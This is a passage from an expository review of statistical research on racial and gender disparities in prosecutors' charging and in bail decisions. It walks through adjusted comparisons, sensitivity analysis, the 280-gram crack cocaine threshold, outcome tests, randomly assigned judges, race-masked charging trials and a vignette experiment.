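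Starr and Rehavi also looked for indirect evidence on the missing details. In the last three years with reliable figures on drug seizures, 2001 to 2003, adding quantity to the controls made little difference. In property cases, the losses recorded at sentencing tended to be larger for white defendants than for comparable Black defendants. Black defendants received worse adjustments for their role in group offences, but only by 0.04 levels on a 43-level scale. Prosecutors may have shaped the figures on losses and roles too, since these come from sentencing. But if plea bargaining understated the severity of white defendants' conduct, as Starr and Rehavi suspect it did with drug quantities, the true difference in severity would explain even less of the gap.

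The estimates also depend on how officers describe what they see. If federal agents record more serious offences for Black suspects than for white suspects who did the same thing, the estimates will understate any harsher treatment by prosecutors, as happened in the simulation without the police report. Rehavi and Starr think this error is more likely than the reverse because research on policing has more often suggested bias against Black suspects than in their favour. They admit that the error could run the other way if sympathetic officers softened their reports, and that most of this research covers local police, who may differ from federal agents.

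Starr and Rehavi therefore write of "unexplained disparity" and don't claim to have proved discrimination. Still, a missing fact would have to be quite important to explain the whole five-point gap in mandatory-minimum charges. If it raised the chance of such a charge by 25 percentage points, it would have to be 20 points more common among Black men than among white men with the same arrest offence, criminal history and district (0.25 × 20 = 5). That could happen if, for example, Black men were much more likely than white men to have had their guns in their hands rather than in their cars, but that would be a large difference to remain after so many adjustments.

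Starr and Rehavi also cite an anecdote about the kind of reasoning that could produce the gap. A former U.S. Attorney described a prosecutor who wanted to drop the gun charge against a drug dealer because the man had grown up on a farm and his gun was a rifle. The supervisor pointed out that the man was still a drug dealer with a gun. The prosecutor's reason for leniency would not appear in any database, though one story can't establish how often prosecutors reason this way.

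### San Francisco and the charges that police choose

San Francisco's district attorney asked outside researchers to look for racial disparities in the office's cases. MacDonald and Raphael (2020), in *Effect of scaling back punishment on racial and ethnic disparities*, studied cases from 2010 to 2016 and measured how much of the gaps in court outcomes different case characteristics could explain. The offence, the person's criminal history, whether the person was already under the supervision of the justice system, and detention before trial together accounted for nearly all of the gaps. According to Gaebler and colleagues, MacDonald and Raphael also found that prosecutors charged white people slightly more often than similarly situated Black people.

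This is evidence against strong bias by the city's prosecutors, but some of the explanatory factors are themselves decisions of the justice system. Pretrial detention, for example, comes after the arrest and may depend on what prosecutors ask for. How much weight courts give each factor is also a policy choice. In late 2014, California voters turned some drug and property felonies into misdemeanours. Racial gaps in convictions and prison sentences then narrowed because criminal history, existing supervision and pretrial detention began to count for less. Under the old rules, an analyst would have classed those parts of the gap as explained, even though changing the rules could reduce them.

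The charges at arrest may not be neutral either. The Quattrone Center, a research centre on criminal justice, examined 10,753 San Francisco public defender cases from 2011 to 2014. According to the Bay Area Reporter, a local newspaper, police booked people of colour on more severe charges, and the racial disparities in later outcomes stemmed largely from those charges. The city's public defender responded by setting up a unit to check initial charges for bias. A police spokesman replied, in KTVU's *Black people in San Francisco treated unfairly starting at booking stage*, that officers choose charges according to the elements of the crime and need only probable cause for an arrest. Case records alone can't settle this dispute because they don't contain an independent account of what each person did.

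If the public defender is right, controlling for the booking charge could make prosecutors look fairer, or more lenient toward Black people, than they are. Suppose police book 100 white people and 100 Black people for robbery. Ninety of the white people but only 70 of the Black people committed robbery. The rest committed simple theft, and officers exaggerated their cases. Prosecutors work out what really happened and charge 80% of robberies and 40% of thefts, regardless of race. They will charge 76 of the white people and 68 of the Black people. An analyst who matched cases on the booking charge would see an eight-point advantage for Black people that doesn't exist. If prosecutors instead charged Black people eight points more often at each level of true severity, the analyst would find no gap.

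A slightly higher charging rate for white people in San Francisco could therefore reflect mild leniency towards Black people, equal treatment after exaggerated bookings, or harsher treatment of them that the exaggeration hides. Better data would help distinguish these possibilities but are hard to obtain. The Safety and Justice Challenge's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Disparities From Arrest to Sentencing* (2026) followed San Francisco cases through the same stages, but limits in the quality of the records constrained its analysis.

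### A county with almost no racial gap

Gaebler and colleagues had unusually detailed records of felony arrests from 2013 to 2019 in an unnamed county. Their race analysis includes 25,918 arrests, 14,686 of Black people and 11,232 of non-Hispanic white people. Their gender analysis includes 34,871 arrests, 29,283 of them of men. For each case they knew the alleged offences, the person's criminal history, the time and place, and whether there was body-camera footage, a weapon, an elderly victim or gang involvement.

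Prosecutors charged 51% of Black arrestees and 50% of white arrestees. The gender gap was larger, with 51% of men and 45% of women charged. The researchers checked overlap by predicting each arrestee's race or gender from the rest of the file. Few predictions were close to certain, so most cases had plausible counterparts in the other group. The researchers then adjusted for the recorded features with a linear regression.

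| Comparison | Adjusted difference in charging rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black compared with white arrestees | −0.008 | −0.018 to 0.002 |
| Men compared with women | 0.025 | 0.014 to 0.037 |

Prosecutors were 0.8 percentage points less likely to charge Black people than similar white people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They were 2.5 points more likely to charge men than similar women, which is less than half the raw gap between men and women.

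These results are consistent with the federal ones. The county analysis covers only whether prosecutors filed charges at all, and the federal data also show almost no racial difference in that decision. An office could charge equal shares of Black and white arrestees but choose more severe charges for Black arrestees, and this kind of analysis would miss the difference.

Equal charging rates can still have a disparate impact. In the county data, prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly identical rates across 1,637 alleged drug possession cases, 46% overall. But 62% of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population. Gaebler and colleagues argue that if prosecuting drug possession doesn't serve the community's goals, the burden on Black residents is unjustified even without disparate treatment.

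The records also lack some of what prosecutors saw, including forensic evidence. The recorded features still predict charging well. Given one charged case and one uncharged case, the model assigns the higher probability to the charged one 86% of the time. But this doesn't guarantee an unbiased comparison, because even a modest missing factor can outweigh a difference of 0.8 points. In the researchers' simulation, leaving out the police report shifted the estimate by about twice that much.

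### Calculating how strong a missing factor would have to be

A *sensitivity analysis* turns this worry into a number. Gaebler and colleagues used a method from Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett's *Making Sense of Sensitivity* (2020), which describes a missing factor by two quantities. Each is a *partial R²*, meaning the share of the remaining variation that the factor would explain:

- R²(Y) is the share of the variation in charging that the factor would explain, after accounting for race and the recorded features.
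- R²(Z) is the share of the variation in race that it would explain, after accounting for the recorded features. It is high if the factor is much more common in one group's cases than in otherwise similar cases from the other group.

For example, suppose race and the recorded features explain 40% of the variation in charging, and adding forensic evidence would raise this to 46%. The evidence would explain 6 of the remaining 60 percentage points, so R²(Y) would be 10%.

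The largest change that the missing factor could make to the estimate is

SE × √[df × R²(Y) × R²(Z) / (1 − R²(Z))]

SE is the standard error of the estimate, and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of cases minus the number of coefficients in the regression. If either partial R² is zero, the change is also zero. A larger dataset doesn't reduce the change, because the standard error shrinks at the same rate as the square root of df grows.

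Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the result with a *robustness value*. This is the strength at which a missing factor, if it explained equal shares of the remaining variation in charging and in race, could reduce the estimate to zero. Call this shared strength *v*, and let *f* be the size of the estimate divided by SE × √df. Setting the largest change equal to the estimate gives

v / √(1 − v) = f

Squaring both sides and solving for *v* gives

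v = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

Gaebler and colleagues plot the possible changes but don't report robustness values, which can be approximated from their published confidence intervals. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error for race is 0.020 / 3.92, or 0.0051. With 25,918 cases, √df is about 161, which makes *f* about 0.0097 and the robustness value about 1.0%. For gender, the standard error is 0.0059, *f* is 0.023 and the robustness value is about 2.3%. The robustness value for making the gender difference statistically insignificant is only about 1.2%.

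An example makes these percentages of remaining variation easier to picture. Evidence present in about half of all cases would reach the 1% threshold for race if it were ten percentage points more common in white people's cases than in comparable Black people's cases and raised the chance of a charge by about eight points. Ten percent of eight points is 0.8 points, which is enough to erase the estimate. To reach the threshold for gender, the evidence would have to be about 20 points more common in men's cases and raise the chance of a charge by about 12 points. Both scenarios are plausible for evidence such as a cooperative witness or a fingerprint.

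The race result looks particularly fragile mainly because the estimated difference, 0.8 points, was already close to zero. Almost anything could change its sign, and for most purposes the sign of such a small difference doesn't matter. It is more useful to know how strong a factor would have to be to hide a substantial penalty against Black arrestees, which the figures below show using the same formula.

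| What the missing factor would have to do | Change in the estimate | Strength needed for both charging and race |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the race difference | 0.8 points | about 1% |
| Erase the gender difference | 2.5 points | about 2.3% |
| Hide a 5-point penalty against Black arrestees | 5.8 points | about 7% |
| Hide a 13-point penalty against Black arrestees | 13.8 points | about 15% |

Unrecorded evidence present in half of all cases could hide a five-percentage-point penalty only if it were about 26 points more common in white people's cases and raised the chance of a charge by about 22 points. The data therefore count much more strongly against a large racial penalty than against a small one.

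### Comparing the missing factor with recorded ones

An analyst still has to decide whether a missing factor of 1%, 7% or 15% is realistic. Cinelli and Hazlett recommend using the recorded factors as benchmarks. The analyst removes one or more of them from the regression and measures how much they explained about charging and about race. This gives a pair of partial R² values to compare with those that a missing factor would need.

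Gaebler and colleagues did this for five sets of features. A missing factor as strong as criminal history, or as whether the case involved a weapon, could not change the sign of either the race or the gender estimate. One as strong as the alleged offences or the police district could easily reverse the race estimate and would come close to reversing the gender estimate. The most extreme benchmark was every recorded feature except the alleged offences. With a missing factor that strong, the racial effect could be more than 13 percentage points.

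The researchers conclude that perceived race and gender have limited effects on charging in this county, and they describe the estimates as moderately robust. That seems reasonable if it means that a very large racial effect is unlikely. An unrecorded factor is unlikely to be as strong as criminal history, location, weapons and everything else on file apart from the offence combined. But the conclusion is less secure for an effect of a few points. The alleged offences are a relevant benchmark here, because the strength of the evidence could plausibly matter to a prosecutor as much as the type of crime does.

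The method's main weakness is that no one can tell from the data how strong the missing factor is. Gaebler and colleagues write, "One cannot know the exact nature and impact of unmeasured confounding." They rely on expert knowledge and intuition to choose among the benchmarks. Readers who accept every number in the analysis can therefore still disagree about the race result. They will accept it if they think forensic evidence matters about as much as criminal history, but not if they think it matters as much as the offence.

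Recorded factors may also be a poor guide to missing ones. Offices tend to record facts that fit easily on a form, such as the date of an arrest or the number of prior convictions. A prosecutor's impression that a witness is lying is harder to record this way, but it can be enough to end a case. The benchmark also depends on how the analyst groups the features. "Alleged offences" covers many variables, so it will look stronger than any one of them alone.

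The recorded features don't reliably show even the direction of the error. In the county data, 60% of Black arrestees and 49% of white arrestees had a prior arrest, and robbery made up 10% of Black people's cases but 5% of white people's. These figures suggest that the unrecorded parts of Black people's cases might also be more serious. However, weapons were more common in white people's cases (16% compared with 13%), so an analyst who assumed that the missing evidence followed the recorded evidence would have to choose which recorded feature to rely on.

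A small sample of complete case files could help show whether unrecorded severity explains a disparity, which more charging records can't do. An auditor could draw the files at random, ask readers who don't know each person's race to rate the evidence, and measure how strongly the ratings relate to race and to charging. With 500 files from each group, a ten-point difference in how often some piece of evidence appears would be about three standard errors, which is large enough to detect. The auditor could then estimate the effect of the missing factor instead of guessing at it, at least for evidence the office had kept.

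## Rule changes, random assignment and masked files

Some researchers have tried to avoid measuring unrecorded severity by looking for comparisons in which it cancels out. Such comparisons can come from a change in the law, a court that assigns cases to judges almost at random, or an office that hides race from its prosecutors. These designs still rest on assumptions, but they are often easier to check than the claim that a database captures everything relevant about a case.

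### A new threshold for crack cocaine

Rehavi and Starr left drug cases out of their main analysis because arrest codes omit the quantity of the drug. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, used a change in the law to study crack cocaine cases. In August 2010, the Fair Sentencing Act raised the threshold for a ten-year mandatory minimum in these cases from 50 to 280 grams. Before the change, very few cases involved amounts just over 280 grams. If many did afterward, someone was probably adjusting quantities to reach the threshold.

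Prosecutors can do this legally. The quantity used at sentencing is the total the person was responsible for trafficking, which can be much more than the police found. A prosecutor can add amounts that an informant describes, or hold one member of a conspiracy responsible for the whole group's sales. If police seize 150 grams, the prosecutor can try to prove another 130 or leave the figure at 150.

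Tuttle compared 41,253 defendants sentenced under the old threshold with 9,020 sentenced under the new one. About 0.5% of the earlier cases fell between 280 and 290 grams. After the change, that share rose by 3.4 percentage points for Black and Hispanic defendants and by 1.4 points for white defendants. Only 544 of the later defendants were white, so Tuttle checked whether chance could explain the gap. He ran 500 simulations that gave white defendants the same odds of landing in this range as Black and Hispanic defendants, and only six produced a gap as large as the real one. Differences between federal districts explain part of the gap, but about 60% of it remains after allowing each district its own change in 2010.

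This pattern doesn't by itself rule out a difference in severity. Suppose, with invented figures, that prosecutors raise one in ten cases between 200 and 280 grams to the new threshold, regardless of race. If 30% of Black defendants' cases and 10% of white defendants' cases fall in that range, the share at the threshold would rise by three points for Black defendants and one point for white defendants. That gap would be about as large as the one Tuttle found, even though prosecutors treated everyone alike.

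Tuttle therefore examined where the extra cases came from. The drop in the share of cases between 50 and 280 grams was large enough to account for about 80% of the increase (95% confidence interval 48% to 114%). This suggests that prosecutors were mostly raising smaller quantities rather than bargaining larger ones down. Before 2010, 100 grams and 250 grams both triggered the ten-year minimum, so prosecutors had little reason to inflate amounts in this range. The amounts they recorded between 60 and 280 grams in those years were nearly identical by race, and a statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.79). Drug seizures and a survey of prison inmates also showed similar involvement by race.

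Cases at 50 to 60 grams need separate treatment because prosecutors may already have adjusted them to reach the old threshold. The share of Black and Hispanic defendants in this range fell by 0.5 percentage points after 2010. Even if all of those cases moved to 280 grams, the remaining increase would be 2.9 points, about twice the increase for white defendants.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison that controls only for the arrest offence. It covers the part of severity that determines whether the minimum applies, and it uses amounts from a period when prosecutors had less reason to distort them. The earlier amounts could still be inaccurate, but they would hide greater involvement by Black and Hispanic defendants only if prosecutors had exaggerated white defendants' amounts before 2010 and then done the opposite at the new threshold, which seems unlikely.

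A difference in the available evidence is a more plausible explanation. Two defendants may have sold the same amount, but a prosecutor may have a credible informant against only one of them. If such informants were more common in Black and Hispanic defendants' cases, prosecutors could have raised those defendants' amounts more often without considering race. Tuttle found the gap in cases with and without conspiracy charges, and it was similar in districts that rejected many cases for weak evidence and in districts that rejected few. It also appeared among defendants with similar criminal histories, though it wasn't statistically significant among those with the longest records. These checks make the explanation less likely, but the sentencing data omit some of what prosecutors knew.

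The clustering at 280 grams appears in prosecutors' case-management files but not in records of drug seizures, which suggests that it comes from prosecutors rather than police. Among prosecutors with at least ten drug cases after 2010, about 30% had an unusually high share at 280 to 290 grams. For most prosecutors, one such case was enough to meet this definition, but more than half of those who met it had at least two. Methods that allow for chance and for differences between caseloads gave estimates of 22% to 30%. Prosecutors whose cases had clustered at the old threshold were also more likely to have cases at the new one, and prosecutors with clustered cases tended to keep having them after moving to another district. The case files don't record defendants' race, so Tuttle estimated it from the racial mix of defendants in each district and month. The data therefore can't show how each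 prosecutor treated Black and white defendants.

The Supreme Court's June 2013 decision in *Alleyne v. United States* provided another test. Before the ruling, a judge could decide that a quantity triggered a mandatory minimum if the evidence made it more likely than not. Afterward, a jury had to decide, and the standard was proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The share of cases that prosecutors recorded at 280 to 290 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016. In the main analysis of the months around the ruling, Tuttle estimates an immediate drop of 15 percentage points, but the standard error is 9 points, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

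The Attorney General also told prosecutors in August 2013 to avoid mandatory minimums for some nonviolent defendants with short criminal records. That probably doesn't explain the fall in clustering, because about two-thirds of the defendants at 280 to 290 grams had criminal histories too long to qualify, and clustering didn't change when the next administration withdrew the policy in 2017. More likely, some of the quantities rested on evidence too weak to convince a jury. The case files don't include defendants' race, so they can't show whether prosecutors relied on weak evidence more often against Black and Hispanic defendants.

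Crossing the threshold added about two years to a sentence. The racial gap in clustering was about 2.3 points in states with above-median rates of Google searches for a racial slur, and 1.1 points elsewhere. Tuttle treats this as suggestive evidence of hostility, but it is fairly weak evidence of motive because the searches reflect a state's residents, not its prosecutors. The results make a good case for disparate treatment at this threshold, but they directly concern only a few percent of crack cocaine cases.

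### Comparing outcomes instead of decisions

Tuttle's study, like an ordinary adjusted comparison, measures how often decisions go against each group. Tuttle cites a critique by Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2024), who argue that this approach can identify hostility only under two conditions. The first is close to subset ignorability. The second is that the decision-maker does not use race to predict the costs or results of a decision. For example, a prosecutor who charged Black suspects more readily because he or she expected them to have weaker lawyers would break the second condition without hostility, but this would still be disparate treatment. The second condition therefore matters mainly to researchers who want to identify a motive.

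An *outcome test* tries to avoid the problem of unrecorded factors by looking at how decisions turned out. The economist Gary Becker proposed it to detect discrimination. If a bank's Black borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally creditworthy Black applicants. If prosecutors win convictions less often against Group B, they may be charging its members on weaker evidence. The auditor doesn't need to see that evidence, because its strength should affect the conviction rate whether or not a database records it.

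The test has to compare the weakest cases that prosecutors are willing to charge in each group, but a conviction rate averages over all the cases they charge. In the invented example below, prosecutors charge anyone with at least a 50% chance of conviction, regardless of group.

| Chance of conviction | Group A's cases | Group B's cases | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 20 | Charge |
| 60% | 20 | 40 | Charge |
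| 20% | 40 | 40 | Do not charge |

Prosecutors charge 60 people from each group. They can expect to convict 48 from Group A (36 + 12), or 80%, and 42 from Group B (18 + 24), or 70%. An outcome test would wrongly suggest that they accept weaker evidence against Group B. Group B's conviction rate is lower only because more of its cases are close to the 50% threshold. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*.

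Infra-marginality can also hide disparate treatment. Suppose prosecutors start charging 12 of Group A's weakest cases but none of Group B's. They will win about 2.4 more convictions, which brings Group A's total to 50.4 out of 72, or 70%. The conviction rates now match, so the test doesn't detect that prosecutors have begun to treat Group A more harshly.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can produce misleading results in practice. They developed a *threshold test*, which jointly estimates the standard applied to each group and the spread of risk within each group. But Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, caution that the estimates are sensitive to the mathematical form the analyst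 chooses for those risks, and that the data alone can't determine them.

Gaebler and Goel propose combining decision rates with outcomes. In a charging study, their test would detect a lower standard of evidence for Group B only if prosecutors charged its members more often and convicted them less often. It would not detect a lower standard in the table above, because prosecutors charge 60% of each group.

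The reasoning is short. Suppose prosecutors charge Group B more often and convict it less often, even though they require evidence at least as strong as they do for Group A. There are two possibilities:

- If Group B's cases are generally weaker, prosecutors should charge its members no more often than Group A's, but they charge them more often.
- If Group B's cases are generally stronger, prosecutors should convict the people they charge at least as often as in Group A, but they convict them less often.

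Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so prosecutors must be applying a lower standard to Group B.

Group B's cases are "generally stronger" if the ratio of Group B's cases to Group A's never falls as the chance of conviction rises, and "generally weaker" if it never rises. Statisticians call this the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, and the combined test can fail without it. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It lends to 38% of one group, whose borrowers repay 67% of the time, and to 50% of the other, whose borrowers repay 62% of the time. The combined test would find discrimination against the first group, although the bank uses the same standard for both. This happens because the first group contains more very safe and very risky applicants.

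Gaebler and Goel found that the property held approximately in data on lending, bar exams, reoffending and police searches. They then applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

An outcome test is less convincing for charging than for searches, because conviction is an imperfect measure of whether a charge was justified. If juries convict members of Group B on weaker evidence, the group's conviction rate will be too high and may hide that prosecutors apply a lower standard when charging them. Prosecutors may also knowingly pursue some weak cases, such as domestic violence cases in which the victim is in danger.

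### Missing outcomes and randomly assigned judges

Auditors also don't know how the cases that prosecutors dropped would have ended. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which the decision determines whose outcomes appear in the data. It is especially clear in bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a released defendant misses a hearing or is arrested again, but can't find out what a detained defendant would have done. An auditor therefore can't simply compare the release rates of equally risky Black and white defendants. Using only released defendants doesn't solve the problem, because judges chose them partly for their low risk.

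Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released about 77% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants. Among cases from the same court and period, the gap was 6.8 percentage points. They wanted to know how much of this gap would remain between white and Black defendants who were alike in whether they would commit misconduct if released. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again.

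An invented example shows what information they needed. A judge hears 100 cases from each group, with these results:

| Result | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then misconduct | 18 | 20 |
| Released, no misconduct | 63 | 48 |
| Detained | 19 | 32 |

The judge released 81 of 100 white defendants and 68 of 100 Black defendants, a gap of 13 percentage points. Suppose the auditor somehow learned that 30 of the white defendants and 40 of the Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Among these people, the judge released 60% of the white defendants (18 of 30) and 50% of the Black defendants (20 of 40). Among those who would not have committed misconduct, the judge released 90% of the white defendants (63 of 70) and 80% of the Black defendants (48 of 60). The gap is ten points in both comparisons, so differences in risk account for only three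 of the original 13 points.

The auditor only needs to know how many detained defendants in each group would have committed misconduct, not which ones. Arnold and colleagues estimated this from differences between judges. New York rotates judges through arraignment shifts, so within the same court and period, chance largely determines which judge hears a case. Judges therefore receive similar defendants but release different proportions of them. If one judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants in each group would show that group's average risk.

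No judge releases every defendant, so the researchers extrapolated from the most lenient judges. Suppose 26% of the defendants released by judges with a 70% release rate commit misconduct, rising to 28% for judges who release 80% and 30% for judges who release 90%. Extending a straight line through these points to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 32%. In the real data, a straight line gave estimates of 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for Black defendants. Curved lines gave similar results.

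By their most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap remained between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They also estimated that 87% of judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants with the same potential. Their method accounts for unrecorded differences in risk without requiring the auditor to know what each judge saw.

The method assumes that cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Defendants' recorded characteristics were consistent with this, though only narrowly in some tests. The method also assumes that the pattern among lenient judges continues up to a release rate of 100%, and that misconduct is the right measure of what judges may legitimately consider. That last assumption may not hold, because New York law required judges to consider only whether defendants would return to court, while the main measure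 also counts new arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol. The researchers still found a disparity when they used narrower definitions of misconduct.

The 4.2-point gap measures disparate impact, and disparate treatment may account for only part of it. A judge who applied the same rule about prior convictions to everyone could contribute to the gap if the rule predicted misconduct poorly and affected Black defendants more. Arnold and colleagues added a model of how judges make decisions to separate the causes. They found evidence of both racial bias, which in their model includes inaccurate stereotypes, and discrimination based on accurate predictions about each group. That result depends on stronger assumptions than the 4.2-point estimate does.

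To apply the design to charging, prosecutors would have to receive similar cases by chance, and there would have to be a clear measure of whether each charge was justified. Federal prosecutors' offices don't meet the first requirement because they assign cases partly by workload and expertise.

### Hiding race from the prosecutor

Researchers can test for disparate treatment more directly by masking race in some case files and leaving it visible in others. In the invented prosecutor's office described earlier, the raw gap in charging rates was the sum of differences in case mix and differences in treatment. If a coin toss decides which files to mask, the case mix should be about the same in both sets. With race fully hidden, only the case mix can produce a gap, so

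effect of seeing race = gap with race visible − gap with race masked

Nobody has to measure severity, because it affects both gaps equally and disappears in the subtraction.

Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, tried masking in the district attorney's office of a large American county. Their software removed five kinds of information from police narratives: officers' names, other names, locations, explicit mentions of race, and physical details such as hair colour. It replaced each with a label such as "[Victim 1]" so that prosecutors could still follow the story. A prosecutor read the masked narrative, along with the proposed charges and some basic facts, and recorded a preliminary decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor read the full file, including any photographs or video, and made the final decision. Prosecutors who changed their minds had to explain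 why.

The masking worked fairly well. The researchers gave a team member pairs of masked reports, only one of which involved a Black suspect, and the team member picked the right one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A statistical model given only the alleged offence would pick correctly 63% of the time, so much of the remaining information came from facts that prosecutors needed to see. However, a model given the masked reports reached 75%, compared with 92% for one given the full reports, so some cues had survived, and an experienced prosecutor might have noticed them.

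The researchers had planned to choose cases for masked review at random, but a supervisor could reassign cases and prosecutors didn't have to complete the review. The masked cases therefore weren't a true random sample, although they looked similar to the others in most respects. The pilot covered about 4,000 cases, and prosecutors completed just over 400 masked reviews. The table shows how often prosecutors eventually filed charges, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

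| Suspect | Charged after masked review | Charged after ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% (44–60%) | 56% (53–59%) |
| Hispanic | 68% (59–76%) | 51% (47–55%) |
| White | 55% (45–64%) | 49% (46–52%) |

After adjusting for differences between the cases, the researchers found no statistically significant effect of masking on charging. They concluded that this agreed with earlier evidence of little disparate treatment in the office.

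In the pilot's raw figures, prosecutors charged Black suspects at a rate seven percentage points higher than white suspects after ordinary review, but three points lower after masked review. One would expect this pattern if seeing race had led to harsher treatment of Black suspects. But the pilot was small, and the margin of error on that ten-point change, calculated from the published intervals, is about 13 points, so the results are consistent with both no effect and quite a large one.

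Prosecutors also made the final decision after seeing the full file, so a finding of no effect could mean that race didn't matter or that it mattered at this second stage. They reversed their preliminary decisions in 144 of 416 cases, dropping 95 that they had expected to charge and charging 49 that they had expected to drop. Many of these reversals were probably legitimate, because the second review included videos and new reports. But prosecutors also learned the suspect's race in that review, so we can't tell whether the new evidence or race led to the reversals.

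California has nevertheless made masked review compulsory. A 2022 law required prosecutors' offices to begin by January 2025. Prosecutors must conduct a masked review, then a full one, and document any change in the decision. *Justice without Sight*, a law review article on the policy, explains that offices may exclude crimes such as homicides and hate crimes if they publish the list and their reasons.

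Poggio (2025), in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*, reported that some offices missed the compliance deadline because of costs and technical problems. San Francisco's office said it needed another $1.4 million. The researchers' laboratory supplied free software to 34 of the state's 58 counties and had begun using a large language model to remove the racial information. In Yolo County, an early adopter, the district attorney said that a study had found no statistically significant racial differences in charging. This is encouraging, but researchers would need to compare masked cases with similar unmasked ones to determine whether masking changed anything.

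A larger randomised trial should be far more informative than the pilot study. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), a registration with the same title as the pilot study, describes a trial of about 49,000 cases at five sites. Prosecutors would review 34,380 of them with race masked and 14,620 in the ordinary way. The researchers calculated that if prosecutors had been charging Black and Hispanic people 2.75 percentage points more often, and masking removed 90% of that gap, the trial would have an 81% chance of detecting the change. However, it uses the same two-stage review as the pilot, so it could still miss disparate treatment that returns once prosecutors see the full file.

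No results from the trial appear to have been published yet. The researchers had listed a start date of June 2023 in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments, but later changed it to January 2025. Their entry, last updated in December 2024, describes the trial as in development and contains no results. In July 2025, Poggio reported that prosecutors in Jackson County, Missouri, were taking part in a randomised trial of masked charging, and that the laboratory might publish findings in 2026.

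## Vignette experiments with prosecutors

In a vignette experiment, prosecutors decide the same invented case, but researchers randomly vary the suspect's race. Unmeasured severity therefore can't explain a gap in decisions between prosecutors who read "Black" and those who read "white". A masked-file trial, by contrast, removes race from real cases.

In the notation used earlier for charging records, random assignment determines whether the researchers observe a prosecutor's Y(b) or Y(w), so the version a prosecutor receives is independent of both potential decisions. The experiment creates this independence by design, while an analyst of charging records has to assume it. Overlap also holds because the researchers send out both versions of the file. One group can still include more of the harsher prosecutors by chance, but the confidence interval accounts for that. The result is narrower,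 however, because it averages over many prosecutors for a single case.

### One incident at a train station

Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019) describe their study in *Race and Class* as the first blinded, randomised experiment on race and class in prosecutors' charging decisions. They had no list of all American prosecutors, so they chose one or two states from each of the Census Bureau's nine divisions and collected email addresses from public websites and freedom of information requests. They invited 4,484 state and local prosecutors to take a fifteen-minute online survey. *Race and Class* reports 467 participants, while *Dimensions of Prosecutor Decisions*, a later article on the same survey by Wright, Cain and Baughman (2024), reports 542 completed responses, or 12% of those invited.

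The file contained reports by two police officers about a 29-year-old man at a train station. His girlfriend had just left him, he was drunk, and he was shouting obscenities and begging for the fare. He had a knife, which he banged on the turnstiles and held at his side when he grabbed a woman's arm. Nobody was hurt, but most of the witnesses were frightened. He gave himself up without protest. Prosecutors also received a list of possible charges, from loitering and disorderly conduct to aggravated assault, with the penalties for each.

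The vignette had five versions. Four gave the man's race as Black or white and his job as accountant or fast-food worker, in every combination. The fifth mentioned neither and served as a baseline. If prosecutors treated the Black and white suspects differently, the baseline could help show whether they were harsher on one or more lenient with the other. The fifth version was also a small trial of race-blind charging.

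The researchers recorded whether each prosecutor would charge a felony, whether the prosecutor would seek a fine or jail time, and how large a fine or how long a jail term. They found no detectable effect of race or class on any of these decisions. They concluded that other causes drive the known disparities in criminal justice.

### What the experiment could detect

That conclusion depends on how large an effect the experiment could have missed. If the five versions went to equal numbers of people, about 434 of the 542 prosecutors read a file that named a race, or 217 for each race. When a share *p* of prosecutors choose some outcome and each group has *n* members, the standard error of the gap between the groups is approximately

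SE = √[2 × p × (1 − p) / n]

A gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. Because estimates vary by chance, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors for a study to have an 80% chance of getting a significant result. If half of all prosecutors had chosen an outcome, the standard error would have been 4.8 percentage points and the detectable gap about 13 points. The actual shares reported by Wright and colleagues were lower, which makes the experiment somewhat more sensitive.

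| Decision | Share of all respondents | Racial gap with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge a felony | 16% | 10 points | 29% |
| Seek jail | 28% | 12 points | 21% |
| Seek a fine | 42% | 13 points | 18% |

With 467 participants, each detectable gap would be about one percentage point larger. A ten-point gap in felony charges would be very large when the average rate is only 16%. It could mean, for example, that prosecutors charged 21% of Black suspects with a felony but only 11% of white suspects.

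Even if the felony rates for the two races had been identical, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have extended about seven percentage points either side of zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in this case, but it can't exclude a gap of five points, about the size of the gap in federal mandatory-minimum charges. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, the researchers would have needed about 850 prosecutors for each race, or roughly 2,100 in total counting the fifth version. At the same response rate, they would have had to invite more than 17,000 prosecutors.

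The experiment was even less able to detect an interaction between race and class. For example, prosecutors might treat a Black fast-food worker more harshly than a white one but treat Black and white accountants the same. With four groups of about 108 people each, the study had an 80% chance of detecting such a difference only if the racial gap in felony charges differed between the two jobs by about 20 percentage points.

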